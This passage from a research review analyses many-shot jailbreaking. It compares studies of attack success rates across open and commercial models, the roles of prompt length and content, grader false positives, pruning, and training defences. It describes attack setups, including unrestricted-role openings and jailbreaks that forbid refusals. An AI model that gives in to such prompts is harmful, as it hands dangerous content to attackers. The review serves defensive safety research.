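The 2024 paper compared different companies' models only on yes-or-no personality questions. In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) measured how often other developers' models comply with harmful requests. They proposed a stronger version of the attack and tested both it and the plain version on five open models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, all released after Anthropic published the attack. They used uncensored open models to write the examples, which covered 12 topics from Anthropic's usage policy.

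The researchers tried each request three times, with a fresh selection of examples each time, and counted a success if any of the three tries produced a harmful answer. The grader was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench's 520 requests that succeeded:

| Shots | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GLM-4 9B | OpenChat 3.6 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
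|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 25.2 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 34.2 | 43.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 16.2 | 7.1 | 34.0 | 45.4 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 31.9 | 8.8 | 32.1 | 48.1 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 45.0 | 10.6 | 36.2 | 50.8 | – |
| 128 | 41.9 | 11.0 | 32.9 | – | – |

Llama's results look most like Claude 2.0's, with almost no success at first and then a steep climb that ended at 64 shots. GLM-4 reached about 34% after eight shots and then stayed roughly level. OpenChat already complied with a quarter of the requests without any examples. OLMo reached only 3%, but the researchers could test it only up to 32 shots because it produced gibberish beyond that, as OpenChat did beyond 64.

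OLMo's context window holds about 4,000 tokens, so 32 examples fit only if they average about 125 tokens or fewer. Examples in the 2024 tests on Claude 2.0 averaged about 340 tokens, so comparing the studies by shot count alone could be misleading.

The three-tries rule also raises the percentages. Llama's success rate per try at 64 shots could be anywhere from 15%, if the three tries always succeeded on different requests, to 45%, if they always succeeded on the same ones. The 2024 tests on Claude 2.0 seem to have used one try per request, so equal percentages in the two studies wouldn't mean equal vulnerability. Changing the number and arrangement of tries can even reverse which attack looks stronger, as Nguyen and colleagues showed with two other jailbreaks.

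Ma and colleagues also tested all five models on 400 HarmBench requests, and the success rates were mostly higher than on AdvBench. Llama's was already 26% with no examples. They attribute the higher rates to the quarter of HarmBench requests that concern copyright, which most of the models carry out. AdvBench therefore shows more clearly how much the examples weaken refusals.

### Why did the rates stop rising?

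Anil and colleagues saw no plateau on Claude 2.0 with up to 205 examples. Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ. One is that small models can accept a long prompt but make poor use of it, so extra examples affect them less than they affect larger models. The other is that some developers, such as Meta with Llama 3.1, had by then trained their models against long-context attacks. If that training focused on prompts with a certain number of examples, a model might resist those prompts better than shorter ones.

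The second explanation could account for an actual decline with longer prompts, but the evidence for a decline is weak. Llama's drop from 45.0% to 41.9% is a difference of 16 requests out of 520, which could be due to chance. Its HarmBench rate also fell slightly between 64 and 128 shots, from 43.0% to 40.3%. There is stronger evidence that the rates stopped rising.

Ma and colleagues also looked for a cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. When a model processes a token, its attention scores determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers averaged these scores over the whole model and, for each example in a 32-shot prompt, calculated the share of attention that went to earlier examples rather than to the example's own text.

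The share rose as the examples accumulated, levelled off around the 24th, and dipped noticeably near the 27th. Ma and colleagues say this may explain why more examples help and why the gains are limited.

The timing doesn't fit well, though, because Llama's success rate on AdvBench rose from 32% to 45% between 32 and 64 shots, after attention to earlier examples had levelled off. The share of attention can't exceed 1, so its growth has to slow eventually, whether or not the attack is still gaining strength. The average also includes every attention head in the model, many of which may have nothing to do with refusals. Measurements on prompts with 64 and 128 examples would be more useful, since the success rate stopped rising between those lengths.

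### The attack with up to 256 examples

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a longer series of tests on Llama 3.1 8B and two larger Qwen models. They adapted Ma and colleagues' code and tried each of the 400 HarmBench requests three times, but used a stricter grader, StrongREJECT. It gives 0 to a refusal or a harmless answer and 1 to a full, specific answer to the harmful request.

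The researchers kept the highest of the three scores for each request and averaged them. They also tested copies of the models from which they had removed a small number of parameters, a process called pruning. The results are average scores, so 0.43 doesn't mean that 43% of requests succeeded:

| Shots | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, pruned | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 14B, pruned | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 32B, pruned |
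|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.001 | 0.078 | 0.006 | 0.103 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.136 | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.004 | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.143 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.218 | 0.245 | 0.171 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.037 |
| 64 | 0.429 | 0.276 | 0.212 | 0.016 | 0.166 | 0.035 |
| 128 | 0.458 | 0.266 | 0.259 | 0.016 | 0.186 | 0.021 |
| 256 | 0.425 | 0.239 | 0.286 | 0.021 | 0.240 | 0.013 |

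All three unmodified models became more vulnerable as the prompt grew, consistent with the 2024 results. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's vulnerability changed very little between one example and 64, then rose from 0.166 to 0.240 by 256. Someone who stopped testing at 64 examples could have concluded that extra examples hardly affected it.

Llama's score rose slightly between 64 and 128 shots, where Ma and colleagues had seen its success rate fall on the same set of requests. This makes it more likely that the earlier drop came from chance or the choice of grader. But Llama's score was about the same at 256 shots as at 64, so both studies found that the attack's success levelled off.

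The two larger Qwen models were still becoming more vulnerable at 256 shots, which somewhat supports the idea that small models make poor use of long prompts. The evidence is limited, because Ma and colleagues stopped at 128 shots with the smaller Qwen model and used different graders. Anil and colleagues had worried that larger models would be more vulnerable, but at 256 shots the biggest model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, was less vulnerable than the 14-billion one. Two models are too few to show whether vulnerability grows with size.

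### Harmful text copied from the prompt

Orgad and colleagues changed graders because many-shot tests are especially prone to false positives. The prompt already contains hundreds of harmful answers. A model that handles long prompts poorly may repeat some of them without answering the final request, and a grader that checks only for harmful content may count the repetition as a success.

Suppose the model that won't discuss gardening receives 200 exchanges about compost, pruning and bulbs, followed by a question about roses. If it replies with a paragraph on compost copied from the prompt, a grader that checks whether the answer discusses gardening will count it as a success, even though the user has learned nothing about roses.

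Llama Guard checks answers for harmful content, so it could make this mistake. Ma and colleagues also used a grader that only searches for refusal phrases, which was even less reliable on Qwen 2.5 7B. With 32 examples, the success rate on AdvBench was 46% according to the phrase-matching grader and 9% according to Llama Guard. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model often wrote something harmless and loosely related to the request instead of openly refusing.

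It isn't clear how much copied text has inflated the published success rates. Orgad and colleagues noticed the problem while reading answers from their pruned models, which often produced degenerate or off-topic text, and they didn't count how often unmodified models do the same. Copying can't fully explain the attack's effect, because the unmodified models' scores also rose under StrongREJECT, which checks whether an answer provides what was requested. The risk is probably greatest when the prompt is close to the longest a model can handle, as it was for OpenChat at 64 shots and OLMo at 32.

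### What happened when researchers removed parameters

In the 2026 study, Orgad and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which parts of a model produce harmful answers. They looked for parameters that contribute strongly to harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. They removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

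Pruning made both Qwen models highly resistant to many-shot prompts. Their scores stayed below 0.05 at every length, and 256 examples had little more effect than one. Pruned Llama was also very resistant with up to four examples, but its score rose to 0.245 with 16, slightly higher than the unmodified model's. With 256 examples, pruning lowered the Qwen models' scores by 93% and 95% but Llama's by only 44%.

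Llama's result is surprising because pruning protected it almost completely from two other jailbreaks, lowering its scores by more than 99%. The many-shot examples may have restored some of the ability that pruning impaired. Orgad and colleagues found that fine-tuning pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, and in one theory of many-shot jailbreaking, examples in a prompt act like temporary fine-tuning.

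That is only a possible explanation, and by itself it doesn't account for the two Qwen models, which stayed resistant even with 256 examples. The researchers caution against reading much into differences between models, because they didn't search for the pruning settings that would most reduce harmful answers. Another possibility is that they removed too few of the relevant parameters from Llama.

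Pruning made the models refuse more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about money, and made them somewhat worse at following instructions. Orgad and colleagues don't offer it as a finished defence, but the Qwen results show that a model can lose nearly all of its susceptibility to many-shot prompts while keeping most of its general abilities.

### Large models in 2026

He and Li, at Simon Fraser University in Canada, designed a different jailbreak and used the many-shot attack as one of their points of comparison. They took the plain version from the code that Ma and colleagues had published and gave each model 256 examples. They used 50 AdvBench requests, which two graders assessed separately, and 80 HarmBench requests, which they assessed with HarmBench's own grader. The table shows the success rates in per cent:

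| Model | Developer | AdvBench, graded by GPT-4 | AdvBench, graded by Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 54 | 50 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 64 | 68 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rates, although Anthropic had known about the attack longer than the other companies and had started work on mitigations before publishing it. The three graders gave similar results for Claude. HarmBench's grader checks each answer against the specific request, so copied text is unlikely to explain a rate of 71%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama Guard counted five successes among the 50 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 counted none. Copied text could cause this disagreement, but so could other grading mistakes.

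Broken code is unlikely to explain the zeros for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because the same attack worked for He and Li on Qwen 2.5 7B. It had a 10% success rate on the 50 AdvBench requests, with Llama Guard as the grader. Ma and colleagues had measured 8% on the same requests with 128 examples. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also gave no harmful answers to the 256-shot prompts.

With so few requests, the percentages are imprecise. A rate of 64% on 50 requests has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the AdvBench results don't reliably separate Claude from Gemini. The gap between 71% and 36% on HarmBench is too large to attribute to the small sample. If a model answers none of 50 requests, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

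The prompts were also shorter than "256 shots" suggests. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, He and Li report an average of three calls to the model and about 101,000 tokens per AdvBench request, so each prompt can have contained at most about 34,000 tokens. That is about half the length of the longest prompts in the 2024 tests, and the results can't show whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would also resist longer prompts.

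He and Li tested only one prompt length on these models, so their results don't show whether longer prompts would have succeeded more often. They also don't report how often requests succeeded without examples. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't seem to comply easily, since another of their comparison attacks, with prompts of about 3,000 tokens, succeeded on at most 2% of requests.

The study doesn't explain why the models differ so much. Model size seems an unlikely reason, as all five are large. Developers may have trained some models to resist many-shot prompts, or a provider may run a separate filter that blocks such prompts before the model answers. An outsider using an API sees only the final result and usually can't tell which protection worked.

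He and Li write that many attacks with fixed prompts no longer work on the most advanced models. Their many-shot results fit this claim for the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot models, but not for the Google and Anthropic models. The average success rate across the three commercial models was 37.5%, but only Gemini's rate was close to that.

OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models by the time the study appeared, and its results for older models may not apply to the newer ones. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI ranked four models by how much it would cost to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack its testers ran, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 did not. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. These results suggest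 that Anthropic's safeguards had become much stronger since Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least for the most dangerous subjects, but a ranking by overall cost doesn't give a success rate for many-shot prompts.

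## Is it the harmful examples or the length of the prompt that does the work?

Adding examples to a many-shot prompt also makes it longer, so the rise in the attack's success rate could come from the harmful content, the length or both. If length alone is enough, a filter that looks for harmful examples would miss a prompt padded with harmless text.

Long prompts of many kinds can weaken refusals, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and on what fills the prompt. Kim and colleagues concluded in 2025 that length is the main cause, but their own figures support only this weaker claim.

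### The case for length

Kim and colleagues presented their study at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2025. They mainly tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They also ran a smaller set of tests on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The prompts contained up to about 128,000 tokens. The standard version had 512 harmful examples of about 250 tokens each, taken from public datasets. Other versions contained harmless questions and answers, a single example repeated hundreds of times, essays by the programmer Paul Graham, or Lorem Ipsum, designers' meaningless, Latin-like placeholder text.

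The 50 target requests were clearly harmful, and models had refused them in a preliminary test. The researchers put the examples in five random orders and graded the answers with GPT-4o, which had been 96% accurate on a sample of 500.

Several results suggested that the prompt's length, rather than its harmful examples, overrode refusals. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 80% to 88% of requests when given 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones, each set totaling about 128,000 tokens. Prompts with harmless examples or filler often worked as well as prompts with harmful examples, and mixing topics gave no consistent advantage. Kim and colleagues inferred that models develop a general tendency to answer, whatever the examples contain.

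Length predicted compliance much less well in shorter prompts. At about 8,000 tokens, the same model complied with 6% of requests after eight long examples, 2% after 32 medium ones and 68% after 128 short ones. The number of examples made a difference of more than 60 percentage points at this length, although Kim and colleagues say it affects only when success starts to decline.

The topics also mattered more than the paper's summary suggests. In the longest prompts, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 43% of requests after examples about discrimination and with 100% after examples about crime. Discrimination was also the least effective of the six topics on Qwen 2.5 14B. It was the only narrow topic that failed in the 2024 mismatch test, so examples about discrimination may simply be weak.

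### Early weakness, decline and rebound

Every prompt in the study opened with an instruction. One told the model that it was a helpful chatbot, another gave it an unrestricted role with its safeguards supposedly switched off, and a third was a published jailbreak that forbade refusals. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded on Llama 3.1 70B with medium-length harmful examples:

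| Examples | Helpful chatbot | Unrestricted role | Published jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 87 |
| 2 | 0 | 49 | 91 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| 32 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 128 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 256 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 512 | 78 | 85 | 78 |

Kim and colleagues report that models are vulnerable at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, become more resistant as the prompt grows, and become vulnerable again near the maximum length.

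The early weakness seems to come from the malicious instruction, because the weakness didn't appear with the helpful-chatbot opening. Prompt length also has little to do with it. With the unrestricted-role opening, one harmless example raised the attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 70B from 3% to 83%, and such examples are only about 250 tokens long. The example may have made the instruction less conspicuous, or shown the model an assistant that answers questions after receiving the instruction.

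The rebound, by contrast, appeared with all three openings. With the helpful-chatbot opening, Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 10% at 256 examples to 92% at 512. But the larger Qwen models reached only 22% and 4%, and the two smaller Llama models stayed at zero.

The rebound can't explain the 2024 results on Claude 2.0. It occurred between about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, close to the Llama models' context limit. Attack success rates on Claude 2.0 were already rising at about 11,000 tokens, well below its 100,000-token limit.

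Kim and colleagues also never tested whether length is enough without harmful examples or a malicious instruction. They used the helpful-chatbot opening only with harmful examples, and all their tests of harmless text and filler used the malicious unrestricted-role opening. A long stretch of harmless text might weaken refusals by itself, or it might only make the model more likely to follow that malicious instruction.

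### Different content at the same length

If length did most of the work, prompts of the same length should have similar success rates. This table compares prompts of about 128,000 tokens, all with the unrestricted-role opening. The figures are percentages of requests that succeeded:

| Content of the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful examples | 85 | 87 | 0 |
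| Half harmful, half harmless | 68 | 50 | 0 |
| Varied harmless examples | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| One harmful example, repeated | 79 | 4 | 0 |
| One harmless example, repeated | 85 | 8 | 1 |
| Questions and answers in Lorem Ipsum | 76 | 10 | 4 |
| Continuous Lorem Ipsum | 95 | 18 | 5 |
| Essays | 15 | 68 | 0 |

Llama 3.1 70B's rates range from 15% to 95%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 4% to 87%. Differences that large can't be due to the small sample of 50 requests. Length may be necessary for the rebound, but the content largely determined whether it happened.

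Varied harmful examples worked better than varied harmless ones on both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but repeating a single harmful example hardly worked on Qwen. Meaningless text was the most effective filler on Llama but one of the least effective on Qwen. Neither prompt length nor harmful content alone explains these results.

In short prompts, harmless examples were more effective than harmful ones on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After eight examples, it complied with 90% of requests if the examples were harmless and 4% if they were harmful. At full length, harmful examples were more effective, which contradicts Kim and colleagues' statement that harmless examples were more effective on Llama models at every length.

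The results in the appendix on Gemini 1.5 Pro also fit the claim poorly, although the researchers say they confirm the same pattern. With Google's optional safety filters turned off, the model complied with 14% of requests when given no examples and 31% after 512 varied harmful examples. The rate was 3% after 512 copies of a harmless example and under 1% after copies of a harmful one, so the higher rate with varied harmful examples may come from their variety. The researchers don't report results for varied harmless examples on Gemini.

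### Why did the harmful examples do so little?

Llama 3.1 8B complied with no requests after 64 or more of Kim and colleagues' standard harmful examples, whichever instruction came first. Ma and colleagues had a 45% success rate on the same model with 64 harmful examples. They counted the best of three tries, but that can't raise a rate of zero to 45%. Kim and colleagues' harmful examples were therefore unusually weak, which made it easier for harmless ones to match them.

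Kim and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Anil and colleagues' 2024 results because the examples came from different sources. Kim and colleagues used public datasets, some of which developers may well have used in safety training, whereas Anil and colleagues had a helpful-only model write new examples. If the attack depends on harmful patterns that the target model hasn't seen before, familiar examples would have less effect.

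They also tested Llama 3.1 8B's base model, the version before Meta trained it to follow instructions, and found it more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones. In the trained version, harmful examples were less effective than they had been in the base model, and harmless ones were more effective. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, which may have taught the model to refuse after a run of harmful answers. If so, harmless text worked better on Llama because it didn't trigger that defence, and the result would not apply to a model without such training.

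The studies also measured different things. Anil and colleagues relied on negative log-likelihood for much of their analysis, while Kim and colleagues counted harmful answers. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues show that Llama 3.1 8B's negative log-likelihood fell steadily as examples were added, but its success rate stayed near zero at most lengths. They add that negative log-likelihood tends to fall in longer prompts anyway. A drop therefore doesn't prove that an attack succeeded. The success rates that Anil and colleagues reported for Claude 2.0 came from graded answers, so this problem doesn't undermine them.

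The 2025 grader, GPT-4o, was told to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so it could count a confused answer without a refusal as a success. Confused answers seem especially likely after 128,000 tokens of Lorem Ipsum, so the 95% rate for that prompt may include answers that would have been useless to an attacker. Copied text causes a similar problem in other many-shot tests.

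### Long prompts without harmful examples

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of prompt length without any examples of compliance. They gave AI agents harmful tasks that required several steps and tools, and padded the prompts with random tokens.

The effect varied by model. At 200,000 tokens, the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano had risen from about 5% to 40%. The rate for xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell from about 80% to roughly 40% according to the paper's main text, or 10% according to its abstract. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at first, then much more often as the prompt neared the model's maximum length.

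A drop in refusals didn't necessarily make a model more dangerous. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell by half. Padding therefore may not work as a jailbreak, because a jailbreak needs a model that can still do the harmful task after agreeing to it.

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, compared long harmless text with the ordinary many-shot attack. Their paper proposes a new attack based on such text. The table gives success rates in per cent on 80 HarmBench requests:

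| Model | No added text | Many-shot | Long harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 45 | 59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24 | 23 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 13 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 50 | 29 |

Harmless text raised the success rate more than harmful examples did on the first three models. On Gemini, the harmful examples more than doubled the success rate, while harmless text barely changed it. This resembles the difference between Llama and Gemini in Kim and colleagues' results. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of prompt were structured differently.

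The content of the harmless text mattered too. On Llama 3.1 8B, text related to the request had a much larger effect than unrelated web code of the same length. So the number of tokens isn't enough to predict the effect, although Shah and colleagues argue that long context is itself a primary cause of weaker safety.

As the harmless text grew longer, Mistral refused less often, but its success rate fell slightly because it became worse at carrying out the requests. Counting only refusals would have made the success rate appear to rise.

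### What length alone can't explain

When Anil and colleagues showed Claude 2.0 examples of insults, it insulted someone who asked about Cantonese opera. About eight examples were enough, so the prompts weren't long. Length might make a model less likely to refuse, but it doesn't explain why the model answered an ordinary question with an insult.

The personality test results are also hard to explain by prompt length. If a long prompt had merely confused Claude 2.0 or made it more willing to answer, we would not expect it to choose the psychopathic option nearly every time, as it did.

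Harmful requests are a less clear case, because a model can already answer many of them and may need little prompting to stop refusing. But in the 2024 mismatch test, diverse examples worked where narrow ones failed.

Dai and Patel provide more direct evidence. Adding harmless examples lengthened their prompts but made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B less likely to comply. Their prompts were much shorter than 128,000 tokens, however, so length could still have a separate effect near the limit of the context window. Dai and Patel also cite research that traced the influence of false or harmful examples to attention heads that copy misleading context, a mechanism that depends on what the examples say.

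Newer models respond to the content of short prompts as well. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, gave several models eight examples and changed only the share that were harmful. In their text-only tests, the results were as follows:

| Harmful examples out of eight | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
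| 2 | 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 29 | 30 |
| 6 | 35 | 36 |
| 8 | 36 | 40 |

Without any examples, the rates were 11% and 19%, so a prompt with two harmful examples and six safe ones had almost no effect. Spreading eight harmful examples over eight categories instead of one also raised GPT-5.4's rate, from 26% to 42%.

These results show that content matters when length is not an issue, but they are limited evidence about ordinary many-shot prompts because Zhang and colleagues had altered the requests by computer to weaken the models' refusals. They also describe safe examples as including refusals, which would push a model more strongly towards refusing than neutral text would.

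### A test that would separate the two causes

A decisive experiment would change only the prompt's content, keeping its length and opening instruction the same. Researchers could ask the model that won't discuss gardening the same question about roses after 50,000 tokens of either gardening answers, cooking answers or Lorem Ipsum. The examples would be responsible if only the gardening answers got the model to answer, and length would be responsible if all three did so equally well.

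The main comparison should use a harmless opening instruction or none. Repeating it with a malicious instruction would show whether a longer prompt amplifies that instruction, which Kim and colleagues' design does not rule out. Examples in each condition should also have the same average length, since Kim and colleagues got very different results with short and long examples.

Researchers would need to test several lengths, from a few thousand tokens to near the model's limit, because the cause could change as the prompt grows. Harmful examples might explain the steady rise on Claude 2.0, while a general breakdown in long prompts might explain the sudden rebound on Llama 3.1 70B. Including harmless questions with known answers would show when the model starts to lose its ordinary abilities.

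The grader should check whether each answer fulfils the specific request, and each condition should include more than 50 requests. The margin of error for the difference between two rates near 50% is about 20 percentage points with 50 requests per condition and about 7 with 400.

The experiment should use large, current models. Most of the evidence that length matters comes from open models released in 2024, and the large models tested since then differ widely in how they respond to both examples and padding. Outside researchers could run the experiment through an API, but the provider's filters might block the harmful examples and let the Lorem Ipsum through. Developers could avoid that problem by testing their own models with the filters turned off.

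## Can further training remove the weakness?

Further training can make many-shot jailbreaking much harder, but nobody has shown that it stops the attack at every prompt length. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that such training raised the number of examples an attacker needed, but each additional example still had its usual effect. Meta and two other researchers later reported better results with Llama 3.1, at least for the prompt lengths they tested.

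### More of the usual safety training

Anil and colleagues first asked whether more of the usual safety training could solve the problem. They measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using the insult test for both stages and deceptive requests for reinforcement learning only.

As training went on, harmful answers to short prompts became less likely, so the intercept of the power law rose. The exponent didn't fall, so each doubling of the number of examples still lowered the score by about the same proportion, but from a higher starting point.

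In the caption under these results, the researchers mistakenly write that training decreases the intercept, but their main text and graphs show an increase. They may have been thinking of the probability of a harmful answer, which falls as the score rises.

Reinforcement learning could have raised the scores just by making the model more confident in its own preferred wording, which lowers the probability of any other text, harmful or not. To check this, the researchers rescaled Claude 2.0's probabilities using six values of temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random. Even the best value reversed only a small part of the intercept's rise during training, so overconfidence explains little of it.

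### Training on the attack itself

The researchers then trained a model on many-shot prompts that contained one to ten examples and always ended with a harmless answer. The example questions, the example answers and the target request could each be harmful or harmless, which makes eight combinations. Most of the harmless material came from existing training data, and the helpful-only model wrote the harmful answers.

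With the gardening model, one training prompt might contain ten exchanges about compost and pruning, then a question about roses that the model declines. Another might contain the same exchanges, then a question about the weather that the model answers normally. A model trained only on the first kind of prompt might learn to refuse anything that follows a list of examples.

The tests used up to 30 examples. After about a billion tokens of training, harmful answers were less likely in short prompts, but the exponent had hardly changed. This result held whether the example questions were harmful or harmless, as long as the example answers were harmful.

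The training did flatten the curve for good answers. At first, examples of good answers made the model more likely to give one. By the end of training they had almost no effect, presumably because the model already gave good answers without them.

Reinforcement learning on the attack didn't change the exponent either, even when many-shot prompts made up half the training mix. It did raise the intercept. The researchers started from a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They replaced the usual harmful requests in its training with many-shot prompts of up to ten examples, and a scoring model penalised harmful answers.

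Raising K, the floor in the power law, would also have helped, but neither kind of training changed it significantly. Anil and colleagues do not rule out that a different kind of training would work better, but they expect one without side effects to be hard to find.

### What can ten examples show about hundreds?

The targeted tests show that a model can learn to answer well after ten bad examples and still be just as sensitive to the next twenty. They are weaker evidence about prompts with hundreds of examples, because the training never included prompts that long and the predictions for trained models beyond 30 examples relied on the power law. The researchers can't rule out that training on longer prompts would have made the models less sensitive to added examples.

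They also don't report how often the trained models complied, only how probable particular harmful answers were. Kim and colleagues later found that these probabilities can keep rising on Llama 3.1 8B while the model still refuses. An unchanged exponent is a reason to worry about longer prompts, but it doesn't prove that they would succeed.

Training on short prompts does help against longer ones for another kind of attack, which adds a computer-optimised string to a harmful request. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), training five open models to refuse requests with 20-token strings reduced the success rate of strings up to 120 tokens long by at least 30%.

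Fu and colleagues also proved a related result for a simplified transformer, which suggests that protecting a model against an optimised string of length M requires training only on strings of length proportional to the square root of M. But an optimised string doesn't teach the model a pattern the way a run of examples does, and the 2024 tests gave no sign that the same rule holds for examples. If it did, training on ten examples might protect against something like a hundred.

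Much longer training might do more than raise the intercept. Arora and colleagues trained small models on five artificial sources of text, then fine-tuned them on just one of those sources. Modest fine-tuning made the other four sources less likely at the start, but the models could still pick them up from examples. With more fine-tuning, the models' knowledge of those sources also faded, though this took more training in larger models. In a real model, that much training might also erase knowledge needed to answer legitimate questions.

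### Meta's training for Llama 3.1

Less than four months after Anthropic published the attack, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta had trained its new models against it. Meta fine-tuned them on safe answers to prompts that contained demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. The company described this as "effectively neutralizing the impact of longer context attacks", even with 256 examples. It also reported little to no effect on needless refusals or most measures of helpfulness.

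The published evidence is weaker than the claim. Meta's safety results are for its largest model, the 405-billion-parameter version, and come from internal tests that outsiders can't repeat. It compares the model with unnamed competitors, but gives no results for the same model without the special training. The final request in its many-shot test was also unrelated to the examples, which may have weakened the attack, depending on how varied the examples were. In the main test of mismatched examples on Claude 2.0, examples from a single unrelated category failed, but a mix from several other categories worked about as well as matching ones.

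The evidence for the claim about needless refusals is also incomplete. Meta measured these refusals with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but it had no such prompts for the many-shot test. Its results therefore don't show whether the training makes the model refuse when, for example, a moderator pastes in 200 labeled abusive comments and asks it to label one more. In its tests of long prompts, Meta found the model much safer than one competitor, but the model also refused more harmless requests.

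Later tests on the 8-billion-parameter version don't fit Meta's description well. Ma and colleagues recorded a 45% success rate with 64 examples, and Orgad and colleagues found that the attack was about as strong with 256 examples as with 64.

Model size could account for part of the difference. Meta found that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to become comparably safe. It adjusted the mix for each size but doesn't report many-shot results for the small model.

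The source of the examples may also matter. Meta's training may have protected the small model mainly against familiar kinds of examples, which would explain why it resisted Kim and colleagues' public examples but not Ma and colleagues' new ones.

It's also possible that Meta removed the extra effect of very long prompts and left medium-length ones dangerous, which would fit the plateau after 64 examples. But the protection doesn't seem to cover the whole context window on every model. In Kim and colleagues' tests, with an ordinary opening instruction, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 4% of requests after 256 examples and 78% after 512. The 4% figure is consistent with Meta's claim, which doesn't extend to prompts with 512 examples.

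### Training Llama on longer attacks

The most detailed results come from *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, by Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who also co-authored the 2024 paper. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which already had Meta's safety training, on about 4,000 more conversations.

Some of the training examples were attacks with 8 to 49 answers to harmful requests, and others were attacks with 8 to 65 insults. Every attack ended with a refusal or a polite answer, and the model learned only from that final reply. The rest of the training data was ordinary conversations about science and everyday life, plus a few number sequences to complete, included to preserve in-context learning.

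Ackerman and Panickssery combined the training with input cleaning, in which the provider deletes genuine role tags from what the user sends, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. Half of the attacks in the training data used genuine tags, and the other half used invented ones inside a single user message.

They tested 100 target requests from each of four collections. Two of the collections had also supplied training data, though the test items were new, and the other two had not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was appropriate. The table gives the percentage that Claude judged inappropriate:

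| Test | Examples | Original model | Original, cleaned input | Trained model | Trained, cleaned input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | 48 | 44 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful requests, second source | 48 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, third source | 28 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Insults | 48 | 96 | 73 | 0 | 1 |

The first column of results confirms that Meta's training hadn't protected the small model. The attack worked even though Ackerman and Panickssery generated only one reply per request, so counting the best of three tries is a poor explanation for Ma and colleagues' high rates.

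The further training almost eliminated inappropriate replies, including on the two new sources. GPT-4's judgements were within three percentage points of Claude's in every case but one. For insults to the original model with cleaned input, GPT-4 judged 54% of replies inappropriate, while Claude judged 73% inappropriate.

Cleaning the input alone stopped the original model from giving harmful answers, but it did not stop insults. This is surprising, since changing the tags had if anything helped the attack on Claude 2.0. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B has trouble working out what unfamiliar tags mean. If so, cleaning would protect a larger model less, and the training would matter more.

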